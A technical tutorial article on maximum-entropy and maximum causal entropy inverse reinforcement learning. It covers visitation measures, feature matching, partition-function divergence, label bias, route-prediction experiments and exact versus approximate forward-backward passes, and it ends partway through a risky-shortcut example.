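# Maximum-entropy and maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning: visitation measures and entropy-regularised planning

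## Background: decision processes, visitation measures and the ambiguity of inferred rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour of an agent, called the demonstrator. A reward is a numerical score for what an agent does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible.

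The usual reason for inferring a reward from demonstrations is that rewards are hard to write. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and distance from pedestrians. Both researchers could drive competently, but they did not believe they could put numbers on those trade-offs. One alternative is to copy the demonstrator's actions directly (behaviour cloning). But small errors then accumulate and lead the learner into situations that no demonstration covered, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. A reward still applies in those situations if it is the right one.

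Maximum-entropy methods are one family of solutions. They choose the most random behaviour that matches the demonstrations on certain statistics, and the calculation produces the reward as a by-product. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the causal version the most popular formulation of the problem. Researchers are still extending it. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends it to very large populations of interacting agents.

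### Decision processes

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a distribution p₀ over starting states, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) for the next state given the current state and action, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. The state and action sets are finite in what follows.

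A stochastic policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory ζ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), with probability

Pr(ζ) = p₀(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) ⋯

That product includes randomness from both the agent's choices and the environment's transitions. The 2008 and 2010 methods differ essentially in how they treat the randomness in the transitions.

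The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards, Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ), and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about a third. Discounting also keeps the infinite sum finite, since it cannot exceed the largest single reward times 1/(1−γ).

### The visitation measure

Expected return looks like an awkward object: an average over infinitely long random sequences. It becomes much simpler once one counts visits. The visitation measure of a policy, which many papers call the occupancy measure, is the expected discounted number of times that the policy visits each state-action pair:

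ρ(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The expected return then takes two lines:

E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)] = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ,ₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s,a)

= Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) = Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s,a) r(s,a)

The lines differ only in the order of summation, which we can change because rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. As *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics* (2026) sets out, the same identity holds for any bounded function of what happens at a step, and we will soon use it for features.

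Suppose a machine is either good or worn, and the first machine is good. A good machine wears out with probability one half each period, the owner always replaces a worn one at once, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. Every visit to "worn" follows a visit to "good" one period earlier, so the discounted visits to "worn" are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 times those to "good". Discounted visits to the two states add up to 1/(1−0.9) = 10, with about 6.90 to "good" and 3.10 to "worn". If a good machine earns 5 per period and a replacement costs 4, we can calculate the expected return without solving a recursion, as 6.90 × 5 − 3.10 × 4, or about 22.1.

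Multiplying ρ by 1−γ turns it into a probability distribution, here 0.6897 and 0.3103, the same shares that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports for its own engine-replacement problem. Without discounting, the long-run shares would be two thirds and one third; discounting gives more weight to the starting state. Some papers, such as *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), include the factor 1−γ in the definition of ρ and others do not, so it is worth checking before comparing formulas. Summing ρ over actions gives the state marginal d(s).

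ρ is useful because expected return is linear in it. Expected return is not linear in the policy, because changing an action now alters which states are visited later. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the benefit of using ρ as abstracting away the recursive structure of the return. For ρ to be valid, visits to each state must equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that each measure satisfying these linear flow constraints corresponds to a policy.

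### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a). In the driving case one entry of φ might record whether the car has just hit another, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. The weights θ are unknown. Define the feature expectations of a policy as the expected discounted sum of its features,

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ)] = Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s,a) φ(s,a)

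Since θ is a constant, it comes out of the sum, and the expected return is θ·μ(π). So a policy with the same feature expectations as the demonstrator earns the same return as the demonstrator under every possible θ, including the true one that nobody knows. An approximate match is enough for approximate performance. If θ has length at most 1 and the two vectors of feature expectations lie within ε of each other, then

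|θ·μ(π) − θ·μ(demo)| ≤ ‖θ‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ(demo)‖ ≤ ε

The converse also holds if the guarantee must cover all weights. If the two vectors differed, the policies would have different expected rewards under a θ pointing along the difference.

Their algorithm finds such a policy iteratively. Each round picks the reward weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes an optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. The algorithm stops when the margin falls below ε. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds this takes grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The final output is a mixture of the policies found, which selects one at random with fixed probabilities at the start of the trajectory and follows it to the end. By linearity, the mixture's feature expectations are the average of the individual policies'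 feature expectations, weighted by those probabilities.

This strong guarantee applies to performance but not to the reward. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their method may never recover the demonstrator's weights. The guarantee also depends on the features. If the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features by a small amount in each state, the loss of performance is proportionately small, but the theorem does not cover a demonstrator who cares a great deal about something missing from φ.

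### Two ambiguities

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already named the first difficulty "degeneracy": a large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal. The visitation measure shows why. A reward r makes the demonstrator optimal exactly when

Σₛ,ₐ r(s,a) · (ρ(demo)(s,a) − ρ(s,a)) ≥ 0 for every achievable ρ

The all-zero reward passes this test whatever the demonstrator does. So does any constant reward, because all visitation measures have the same total. If two rewards pass, so does their sum, and so does any positive multiple of either. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Gleave and Toyer note that changes of scale and potential shaping (adding γ times a function of the next state minus the same function of the current one) never alter which policy is optimal. Other differences do change the optimal policy, perhaps only in states that the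 demonstrations never reached, where the reward is most needed. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, work with the whole set of consistent rewards instead of picking one under an assumed model of behaviour, but they too need extra rules to exclude the constant reward.

The second ambiguity concerns behaviour. Many policies, and many mixtures of policies, have the same feature expectations. Suppose a driver chooses each morning among three routes with no toll, one toll and two tolls, and that the only feature is the number of tolls. The driver pays half a toll on average. This average could come from taking the first two routes equally often, from taking the toll-free route three quarters of the time and the two-toll route the rest, or from any mixture of the two. Feature matching does not determine which of these to choose.

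The same driver shows how serious the first ambiguity can be. An optimal driver never pays a toll if the weight on tolls is negative and always pays two if it is positive, so an average of one half is optimal only when the weight is zero. If we require the demonstrator to be exactly optimal, only the degenerate reward fits, although the data plainly suggest somebody who dislikes tolls but doesn't always avoid them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described both ambiguities, observed that mixtures are unavoidable when demonstrators are imperfect, and used a principle from statistical physics to choose among the mixtures.

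### Entropy, relative entropy and a smooth maximum

The principle needs a measure of randomness. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, supplied the standard one. The entropy of a distribution p is

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A fair coin has entropy log 2, about 0.69 nats. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.33 nats, and a two-headed coin has zero because its outcome is certain. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution over n outcomes, log n.

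Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. It is not a true distance, because swapping p and q generally changes its value. When q is uniform over n outcomes, KL(p‖q) = log n − H(p), so maximising the entropy of p is the same as minimising its KL divergence from uniform. For the nine-in-ten coin relative to the fair one, this gives 0.69 − 0.33, or about 0.37 when computed from unrounded values.

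The last tool is the log-sum-exp function, log Σᵢ exp(xᵢ), which acts as a smooth version of the maximum. Put a temperature α into it, as α log Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/α), and the result always lies between the largest of the n numbers and that number plus α log n. For the numbers 1 and 0 it gives 1.31 at α = 1 and 1.000005 at α = 0.1. Its link with entropy is an identity that one can check by substituting the definitions:

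Σᵢ pᵢxᵢ + α H(p) = α log Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/α) − α KL(p‖q), where qᵢ is proportional to exp(xᵢ/α)

The left side is the average score from picking option i with probability pᵢ, plus a bonus for randomness. On the right, only the last term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q. The maximum is therefore the log-sum-exp, reached by choosing each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its score.

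### The maximum-entropy principle

Jaynes proposed the maximum-entropy principle in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957). When partial knowledge leaves many distributions possible, the principle is to choose the one with the highest entropy, since it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Any other choice would express a preference that the evidence does not support.

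Suppose the partial knowledge consists of averages: Σₓ p(x) f(x) = c for some vector of functions f. Attach multipliers θ to these constraints and one more, λ, to the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to p(x) to zero gives

−log p(x) − 1 + θ·f(x) − λ = 0, and so p(x) = exp(θ·f(x)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) is whatever makes the total 1. Distributions of this shape form an exponential family. To see that this is the true maximum, take any other distribution q with the same averages. Its entropy is

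H(q) = log Z(θ) − θ·c − KL(q‖p)

The first two terms together equal H(p) for every q that meets the constraints. So H(p) exceeds H(q) by KL(q‖p), and the solution is unique.

For the driver, the routes get probabilities proportional to 1, e^θ and e^(2θ). The average is half a toll when θ is about −0.83, which gives probabilities of roughly 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12. The entropy is 0.90 nats, against 0.69 for the even split between the first two routes. The multiplier θ, which enforces the match, can now be read as the reward weight on tolls. It is negative, and a route's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

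Gleave and Toyer mention a second justification, which does not rely on the idea of bias. Suppose a forecaster announces a distribution and incurs a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, while an opponent picks the true distribution from those that fit the constraints. The maximum-entropy forecast minimises the worst-case expected loss, and its expected loss is log Z(θ) − θ·c for every distribution the opponent can pick.

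Neither justification determines what counts as a separate possibility. Suppose the map now lists two toll-free roads instead of one, and the driver still pays half a toll on average. The toll-free roads have a combined weight of 2, and the fitted θ moves from −0.83 to −0.41. This change is reasonable if the second road is real, because avoiding tolls has become easier, so the same average is weaker evidence that the driver dislikes them. But if the map is listing two lanes of one road separately, the inferred dislike has halved only because of how the road was labelled.

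The driver makes one choice a day, so there is only one distribution whose entropy can be maximised. A decision process with many steps has several: the distribution over whole trajectories, which includes the randomness of the environment's transitions; the policy's distribution over actions in each state; and the normalised visitation measure over state-action pairs. All of them can satisfy the same feature constraints, but maximising their entropies generally leads to different policies and different rewards. Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy does not determine which distribution to use.

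## Maximum entropy over whole trajectories

Ziebart and colleagues maximised the entropy of the distribution over whole trajectories, a method now called MaxEnt IRL. The method is exact when the environment is deterministic, so that each action in each state leads to one known next state. Road networks are nearly deterministic, since a left turn at a given junction always leads onto the same street. When transitions are random, the method needs an approximation, which turned out to be its weak part.

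### The exponential distribution

In a deterministic environment the starting state and the actions fix everything else, so a distribution over trajectories describes only how the agent behaves. Let φ(ζ) be the sum of the features along trajectory ζ, without discounting, and let μ̂ be the average of φ(ζ) over the demonstrations. Trajectories may differ in length, because a trip ends when it reaches its destination. The problem is to maximise the entropy

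H(P), subject to Σ_ζ P(ζ) φ(ζ) = μ̂ and Σ_ζ P(ζ) = 1

This is Jaynes's problem with trajectories as the outcomes, so its solution has the same form as before:

P(ζ) = exp(θ·φ(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ_ζ exp(θ·φ(ζ))

The exponent is the total reward of the trajectory, and Z(θ) is the partition function. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a trajectory e (about 2.72) times as likely.

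Doubling every weight squares the ratio between the probabilities of any two trajectories, so the scale of the reward matters here, although it makes no difference to an optimal agent. The demonstrations therefore provide information about the size of θ as well as its direction. The fitted weights are large for drivers who nearly always take the best route and small for erratic drivers.

### The link with maximum likelihood

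Suppose we had started from the exponential formula as a statistical model and looked for the θ that makes the m recorded trajectories most probable. Their average log-likelihood is

L(θ) = (1/m) Σᵢ log P(ζᵢ) = θ·μ̂ − log Z(θ)

This search and the entropy problem are duals of each other. To see why, drop the matching constraint and let θ put a price on any mismatch instead. For a given θ, the best attainable value is

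g(θ) = max over P of [H(P) + θ·(Σ_ζ P(ζ) φ(ζ) − μ̂)] = log Z(θ) − θ·μ̂ = −L(θ)

The middle step uses the log-sum-exp identity from the background section, with α = 1. For a distribution that matches the demonstrations, the bracket equals its entropy, so g(θ) is an upper bound on the entropy of every matching distribution. The exponential distribution that matches the demonstrations reaches this bound. Minimising g is the same as maximising L, so both problems have the same solution θ.

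The gradient has a simple form as well. Differentiating log Z(θ) gives the model's own average of the features, so

∇L(θ) = μ̂ − Σ_ζ P(ζ) φ(ζ) = μ̂ − Σₛ d(s) φ(s)

Here d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the model, again undiscounted. The second form holds because Ziebart and colleagues attach features to states, so the order in which a trajectory visits them doesn't matter. If the demonstrators drive six miles of motorway per trip and the model predicts four, the gradient for motorway miles is +2 and the next step raises their weight. The search ends when the model's expected feature counts match the demonstrators', and then Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee applies. L is concave because its matrix of second derivatives is minus the covariance matrix of the features, so the search can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global.

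With few demonstrations, μ̂ is only an estimate. Ziebart and colleagues note that bounds on its error grow only with the logarithm of the number of features. They also cite Dudík and Schapire's result that requiring each feature to match only within a tolerance adds a penalty to the likelihood, proportional to the absolute value of each weight. This penalty tends to push the weights of uninformative features to zero.

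### The backward and forward passes

The gradient requires d(s), and listing trajectories is hopeless. A driver with two options at each of 30 junctions has over a billion routes. Dynamic programming avoids the list. Let Z(s) be the sum of exp(reward) over all paths from s to the destination. Every such path consists of a first action followed by a path from the next state s′, so

Z(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) · Z(s′) and Z(s) = Σₐ Z(s,a), with Z = 1 at the destination

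The backward pass repeats these two equations until the values converge. The probability of an action is its share of the total, π(a|s) = Z(s,a)/Z(s). If we multiply these probabilities along a path, each Z(s′) in a numerator cancels the same term in the next denominator. The product is then exp(reward of the path) divided by Z at the start, which equals P(ζ).

The forward pass places one visit at the starting state and spreads it out according to those probabilities:

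dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ dₜ(s) π(a|s), summed over the pairs (s,a) that lead to s′

Summing dₜ(s) over t gives d(s). Each step of either pass takes time proportional to the number of roads, regardless of how many routes they form.

Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths from A to B. At A, a driver either takes path 3 or heads for a fork F, where paths 1 and 2 separate. Suppose each path has a total reward of −2, and paths 1 and 2 earn −1 before the fork and −1 after it. The backward pass gives Z(F) = e⁻¹ + e⁻¹ = 0.736. At A, path 3 contributes e⁻² = 0.135 and the road to the fork contributes e⁻¹ × 0.736 = 0.271, for a total of 0.406. So the driver takes path 3 with probability one third and heads for the fork with probability two thirds. The forward pass then splits the two thirds evenly between paths 1 and 2, so each of the three paths has probability one third.

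### Label bias

Earlier probabilistic methods, including Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, instead made the probability of an action proportional to exp(Q*(s,a)), where Q* is the reward of the action plus the reward of the best continuation. In the example, both actions at A have a Q* of −2, so each has probability 50%. Path 3 therefore has probability 50%, while paths 1 and 2, which begin with the same action, have 25% each. On the return trip from B to A, the probabilities change because the roads branch differently, even though the paths are the same.

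This is called label bias, a term from work on labelling sequences of text. It also affects paths with unequal rewards. If we raise the reward of path 1 from −2 to −1.8, it becomes the best path, but the local rule gives it a probability of 30%, against 45% for path 3. The distribution over trajectories gives 38% to path 1 and 31% to each of the other two.

The trouble does not come from choosing one action at a time, since the backward pass also produces a probability for each action. It comes from valuing the fork by its best continuation alone, when log Z(F) counts every continuation. Transport researchers use the same model under the name recursive logit. As *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) describes it, a traveller at each junction adds a random disturbance to the utility of every option and takes the highest. For disturbances from a Gumbel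 distribution, the value of a state satisfies

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(r(s,a) + V(s′))

which is the backward pass written in logarithms, with V = log Z. A traveller who expects such disturbances later on has a reason to prefer the fork, because it leaves two chances of a good one.

The 50, 25 and 25% split is a mistake if paths 1 and 2 are real alternatives, but not if they are one road listed twice, like the two lanes in the background section. In the second case, maximum entropy over trajectories overestimates how many drivers head towards the fork.

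### Tests on road networks

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to predict drivers' routes. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 transitions between segments as actions. They divided the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

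The 22 features of a route were the miles driven on each category of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the number of turns of each kind. All trips shared one set of weights, and only the destination differed. To speed up the computation and limit cycles, the researchers summed over a smaller class of reasonably good paths instead of every path. They compared the result with the local rule and with maximum margin planning, a method for finding weights under which the demonstrated route scores better than the alternatives by a margin. That method can predict a route but does not give probabilities.

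| Model | Share of route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Local rule, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Local rule, cheapest path under its weights | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| MaxEnt IRL | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The differences between MaxEnt IRL and the other models are statistically significant, but MaxEnt IRL leads the local rule by only one and a half percentage points in matched distance, and by about one point if we plan the best route with the local rule's own weights. The gap in log probability is larger. On geometric average, MaxEnt IRL assigned the drivers' actual routes nearly three times the probability that the local rule did. Ziebart and colleagues describe the trips in this last column as training trips in their text but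 as withheld trips in the results caption, so it is unclear which they are.

The model can also be used to predict where a driver is going. After the driver has gone from A to C, Bayes' theorem gives each possible destination g a probability proportional to its prior probability times Z(C→g)/Z(A→g), and the backward pass computes both sums. In one example with five possible destinations, the driver headed west, which was an inefficient way to reach the three eastern ones, and the model put nearly all the probability on the other two.

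Researchers at Google later repeated the comparison with far more data. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports tests in nine metropolitan areas, where a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the whole route. With the richest reward model, MaxEnt IRL was correct on 50.1% of car trips and the local rule on 49.9%. On mopeds and other two-wheelers, the local rule was slightly ahead, with 55.5% against 54.9%. Label bias therefore did little harm here, but this was not a sensitive test of it, because both methods predicted the path with the highest reward, which depends on the learned weights and not on the path probabilities.

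The best results, by a small margin, came from a hybrid that counts all continuations for ten steps and only the best one after that. It also trained 70% faster than MaxEnt IRL. The Google researchers trained it on 110 million routes over a worldwide network of 200 million states, and it predicted the exact route for 49.6% of car trips, compared with 42.8% for Google's hand-tuned costs.

### When the partition function diverges

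Roads contain loops, so there may be infinitely many paths to a destination, and the sum that defines Z can be infinite. Suppose that a driver at the last junction can finish the trip at no cost, or circle one of two blocks at a cost of c and come back to the junction. There are 2ⁿ ways of circling n times, each with weight exp(−nc), so

Z = Σₙ (2e^(−c))ⁿ

The sum is finite only if c exceeds log 2, about 0.69. With c = 3 the model predicts about 0.1 circuits per trip, and with c = 1 it predicts 2.8. With c = 0.5 each additional circuit multiplies the total weight by 1.21, so Z is infinite. Yet every circuit lowers the reward, and the single most likely path still finishes at once.

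*Softstar* (Monfort, Lake and colleagues) distinguishes this case from the more familiar one in which a loop earns positive reward, so the best path never ends. Here loops earn negative reward, so the best path is finite, but the number of paths grows faster with length than their weights shrink.

A general network has a matrix whose entry is exp(r) for each road between two states other than the destination, and zero where there is no road. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* proves that the training loss is finite if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. In the example, the matrix has the single entry 2e^(−c). For Z to be finite, it is sufficient that the entries in every row add up to less than 1, which is easier to check. With three onward roads at each junction, this holds if the reward for each road is below −log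 3 (about −1.10).

Ziebart and colleagues point out that Z is finite at the maximum-likelihood solution if every demonstration reaches its destination in finitely many steps. An infinite Z would give those demonstrations probability zero, so it cannot maximise the likelihood. But the search may still try parameters that make Z infinite before it reaches the solution. The Google researchers saw large spikes in the loss when rewards came close to zero, and they controlled them by choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules carefully. *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* (2022) describes the same difficulty in transport research, where the value function may have no solution even if every attribute of a road lowers its utility. Loops cause no problem when costs are high enough. In an example network in *A tutorial on recursive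 models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019), paths with two or more cycles have a total probability of 0.0009.

A fixed limit on the number of steps always makes Z finite. The plain sum over paths can diverge even when rewards are discounted, although Ziebart and colleagues say that discounting also keeps it finite. Discounting bounds the total reward of each path from below, while the number of paths grows exponentially with their length. The recursion V(s) = log Σₐ exp(r(s,a) + γV(s′)) converges, but its solution is no longer the logarithm of a sum over paths.

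Both loops and large domains make Z hard to compute. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) identifies estimating Z as the main computational challenge in large or continuous domains. Later methods for these domains replace the passes with samples.

### Random transitions

When transitions are random, the probability of a trajectory depends on luck as well as on choice. Ziebart and colleagues handled this by imagining that chance makes all its decisions in advance. Let o be a complete list of the next state that would follow every action. Given o the environment is deterministic, and the exponential formula applies with its own partition function Z(θ,o). Averaging over the lists gives

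P(ζ) = Σₒ P(o) · exp(θ·φ(ζ)) / Z(θ,o), summed over the lists o that are compatible with ζ

This sum is generally intractable. The researchers therefore assumed that the randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z(θ,o) is the same for every o. Z then comes out of the sum, and the probabilities of the compatible lists add up to a product of transition probabilities:

P(ζ) ≈ exp(θ·φ(ζ)) / Z(θ) · Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

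Gammelli and colleagues still teach a separate stochastic form of the model in their 2026 textbook. The approximation makes the strong assumption that Z(θ,o) is constant. Z(θ,o) is large when the random outcomes o make good trajectories available and small when they don't, so the assumption holds only if those outcomes hardly change what the agent can achieve.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same formula without this assumption. Let q(ζ) be the product of the starting and transition probabilities along ζ, leaving out the policy. They minimised KL(p‖q), the relative entropy from the background section, subject to matching features. Setting the derivative with respect to p(ζ) to zero gives

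log p(ζ) + 1 − log q(ζ) − θ·φ(ζ) − λ = 0, and so p(ζ) = q(ζ) exp(θ·φ(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where λ is the multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, q equals 1 for every feasible trajectory, and the problem reduces to maximising entropy. If all trajectories have the same length, it is also equivalent to staying close to an agent that picks its actions uniformly at random. Snoswell and colleagues use this to connect the model with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a 2011 method that stays close to a chosen reference policy instead.

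The derivation identifies the problem that the formula solves but does not justify choosing that problem. Relative entropy penalises departures from the true transition probabilities without forbidding them. Under the solution, the probability of moving to s′ is proportional to P(s′|s,a) · Z(s′), so good outcomes become likelier than they really are. The modelled agent is risk-seeking because it can shift the transition probabilities in its favour, subject to the penalty.

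### Exact and approximate passes

The 2008 forward pass departs from the formula on this point by propagating visits with the true transition probabilities. Snoswell and colleagues proved that it therefore computes the wrong visit counts for the model. A revised version from 2010 has the same fault, and Ziebart confirmed to them that the passes are approximate.

Their counterexample is an environment in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. With two states, whose rewards are 1 and 0, and trajectories of a fixed length, the published pass gives each state half of the visits. The model weights each visit by exp(reward), so the state with reward 1 should get e/(1+e) of them, or about 73%.

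To correct this, Snoswell and colleagues compute two quantities. The forward message α(s) is the total weight of all partial trajectories that end in s at a given time, and the backward message β(s′) is the total weight of all the ways to continue from s′. The probability of a particular step is then

α(s) · P(s′|s,a) exp(r(s,a)) · β(s′) / Z(θ)

Demonstrations of different lengths would make the algorithm's running time quadratic in the longest length. Padding the shorter ones with an artificial state that has no reward and no exit makes the running time linear. On an 8×8 grid, the padding made the algorithm about 100 times faster.

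They tested the correction on FrozenLake, a 4×4 grid of slippery ice where moves often go in an unintended direction. From 50 demonstrations they inferred a reward, computed the best policy for it, and measured how much its state values differed from those of the truly optimal policy. The average error was 55 with the exact passes, 634 with the 2008 passes and 597 with the 2010 passes. The demonstrations were also far more probable under the exact model, with a log-likelihood of −133, compared with −336 for the 2008 version and −365 for the 2010 version.

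A second test used 19,359 taxi trips in Porto, and the exact passes again did best. The 2008 passes did about as badly as random reward weights and far worse than predicting the shortest route. This is hard to reconcile with the Pittsburgh results. Random transitions can't explain it, because the Porto model has none. The cause may be how the passes treat path lengths. The published backward pass starts with a value of 1 at every state and runs for one long fixed horizon, while Ziebart and colleagues restricted their study to reasonably good paths.

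In the two-state environment, actions have no effect, so demonstrations carry no information about the reward. The published passes match the demonstrator's even split under every θ and so correctly leave the reward undetermined. The exact passes match it only if the two states have equal rewards, because under the model an agent that preferred one state would have reached it more often. Something similar may have happened on FrozenLake, where even optimal policies reach the goal in only about 82% of episodes. With all demonstrations included, the exact method's error levelled off above zero however many there were. It fell to zero only when Snoswell and colleagues removed the episodes in which the demonstrator had been unlucky.

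## Causal entropy and the treatment of chance

In a random environment, uncertainty about a trajectory comes from both the agent's choices and chance. Someone crossing slippery ice, for example, chooses where to step but not where to slide. The entropy of the whole trajectory includes both sources of uncertainty, while causal entropy counts only the uncertainty in the choices.

### Splitting the entropy of a trajectory

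Take trajectories with a fixed number of steps and no discounting (γ = 1). The probability of a trajectory is a product of the starting probability, the transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the entropy has three parts:

H(ζ) = H(s₀) + Σₜ H(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) + Σₜ H(aₜ|sₜ)

H(y|x) is conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about y once x is known. The three parts are the initial-state entropy, the transition entropy and the causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer derive the same split but merge the first two. They also multiply the entropy at step t by γᵗ, for consistency with discounted returns and to keep the sum finite over an infinite horizon.

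The agent has no influence over the initial-state entropy. It can't alter the transition probabilities either, but it does choose which of them apply. With the visitation measure, the transition entropy becomes

Σₜ H(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) = Σₛ,ₐ ρ(s,a) · H(P(·|s,a))

This has the same form as the expected return, so maximising trajectory entropy amounts to maximising causal entropy with an extra reward for each action equal to the entropy of the next state. This reward is zero for an action with only one possible result. For an action that leads to one of 1,000 states with equal chance, it is log 1000, or about 6.9, which makes the action a thousand times as likely as a predictable one that is otherwise just as good. Gleave and Toyer recommend causal entropy for random environments because trajectory entropy favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results.

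The calculation assumes that the distribution is realisable, meaning that some policy can produce it in the real environment. Jaynes's principle, applied directly to trajectories, has no such restriction. As *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) points out, the distribution with the highest entropy may then fail to factor into a policy and the true transition probabilities. If it does fail, no agent could behave as the model predicts, because the model gives favourable transitions a higher probability than they have in the environment.

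### Conditioning on what the agent has seen

The idea behind causal entropy comes from communication theory. In a channel with feedback, the sender learns what the receiver got before choosing the next symbol, so each side influences the other. In 1990, Massey built on earlier work by Marko to propose directed information as a measure for such cases. Kramer introduced causal conditioning in 1998. *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (2009) recounts this history.

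Ordinary conditioning on a sequence of states uses all of them, including those that come after the action:

P(a|s) = Πₜ P(aₜ | s₀,…,s_T, a₀,…,aₜ₋₁)

Causal conditioning, with a double bar, stops at the present:

P(a‖s) = Πₜ P(aₜ | s₀,…,sₜ, a₀,…,aₜ₋₁)

The probability of any sequence of states and actions is P(a‖s) times the product of the starting and transition probabilities. The first factor is the policy and the second is the environment. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, accordingly describe the task as estimating an unknown process from its interactions with a known one. The causal entropy is

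H(a‖s) = Σₜ H(aₜ | s₀,…,sₜ, a₀,…,aₜ₋₁)

For a policy that depends only on the current state, this is the third part of the trajectory entropy.

The two kinds of conditioning differ greatly even in simple cases. Suppose a walker at a fork tosses a fair coin to choose left or right. The causal entropy is log 2, but the ordinary conditional entropy is zero because the walker's next position reveals the result. On any road network where different turns lead to different streets, conditional entropy is zero for every policy, so it is the same for a random driver as for a predictable one.

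The same gap separates directed information from mutual information. The directed information from states to actions is H(a) − H(a‖s), and the ordinary mutual information is H(a) − H(a|s). For the walker, the directed information is zero because nothing the walker saw influenced the choice, and the mutual information is log 2 because the choice influenced what the walker saw next. Massey showed that the two quantities are equal when there is no feedback, as *Capacity of a POST Channel with and without Feedback* (2013) notes. For example, carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so tomorrow's weather gives no information about today's choice to carry one beyond what today's weather already gives.

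*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) applied these ideas to inverse reinforcement learning. Its method, MCE IRL, chooses the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature expectations, taking the transition probabilities as given.

The same definition works when the agent sees only part of the state. In one of their simulations, a mechanic tests and repairs the parts of a car that won't start, without knowing which part is faulty. The model therefore conditioned each action on the test results so far and averaged over the hidden faults. It predicted the mechanic's actions better than a model based on past frequencies, even when it had a tenth as much training data. They did not compare it with the 2008 method in this test.

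### A risky shortcut

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the role of chance with an example simplified from Ziebart's *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). An agent can take a safe path with a return of 1, or a shortcut that returns either 1 or −100 with equal chance. The shortcut's expected return is −49.5, so a sensible agent should almost never take it.

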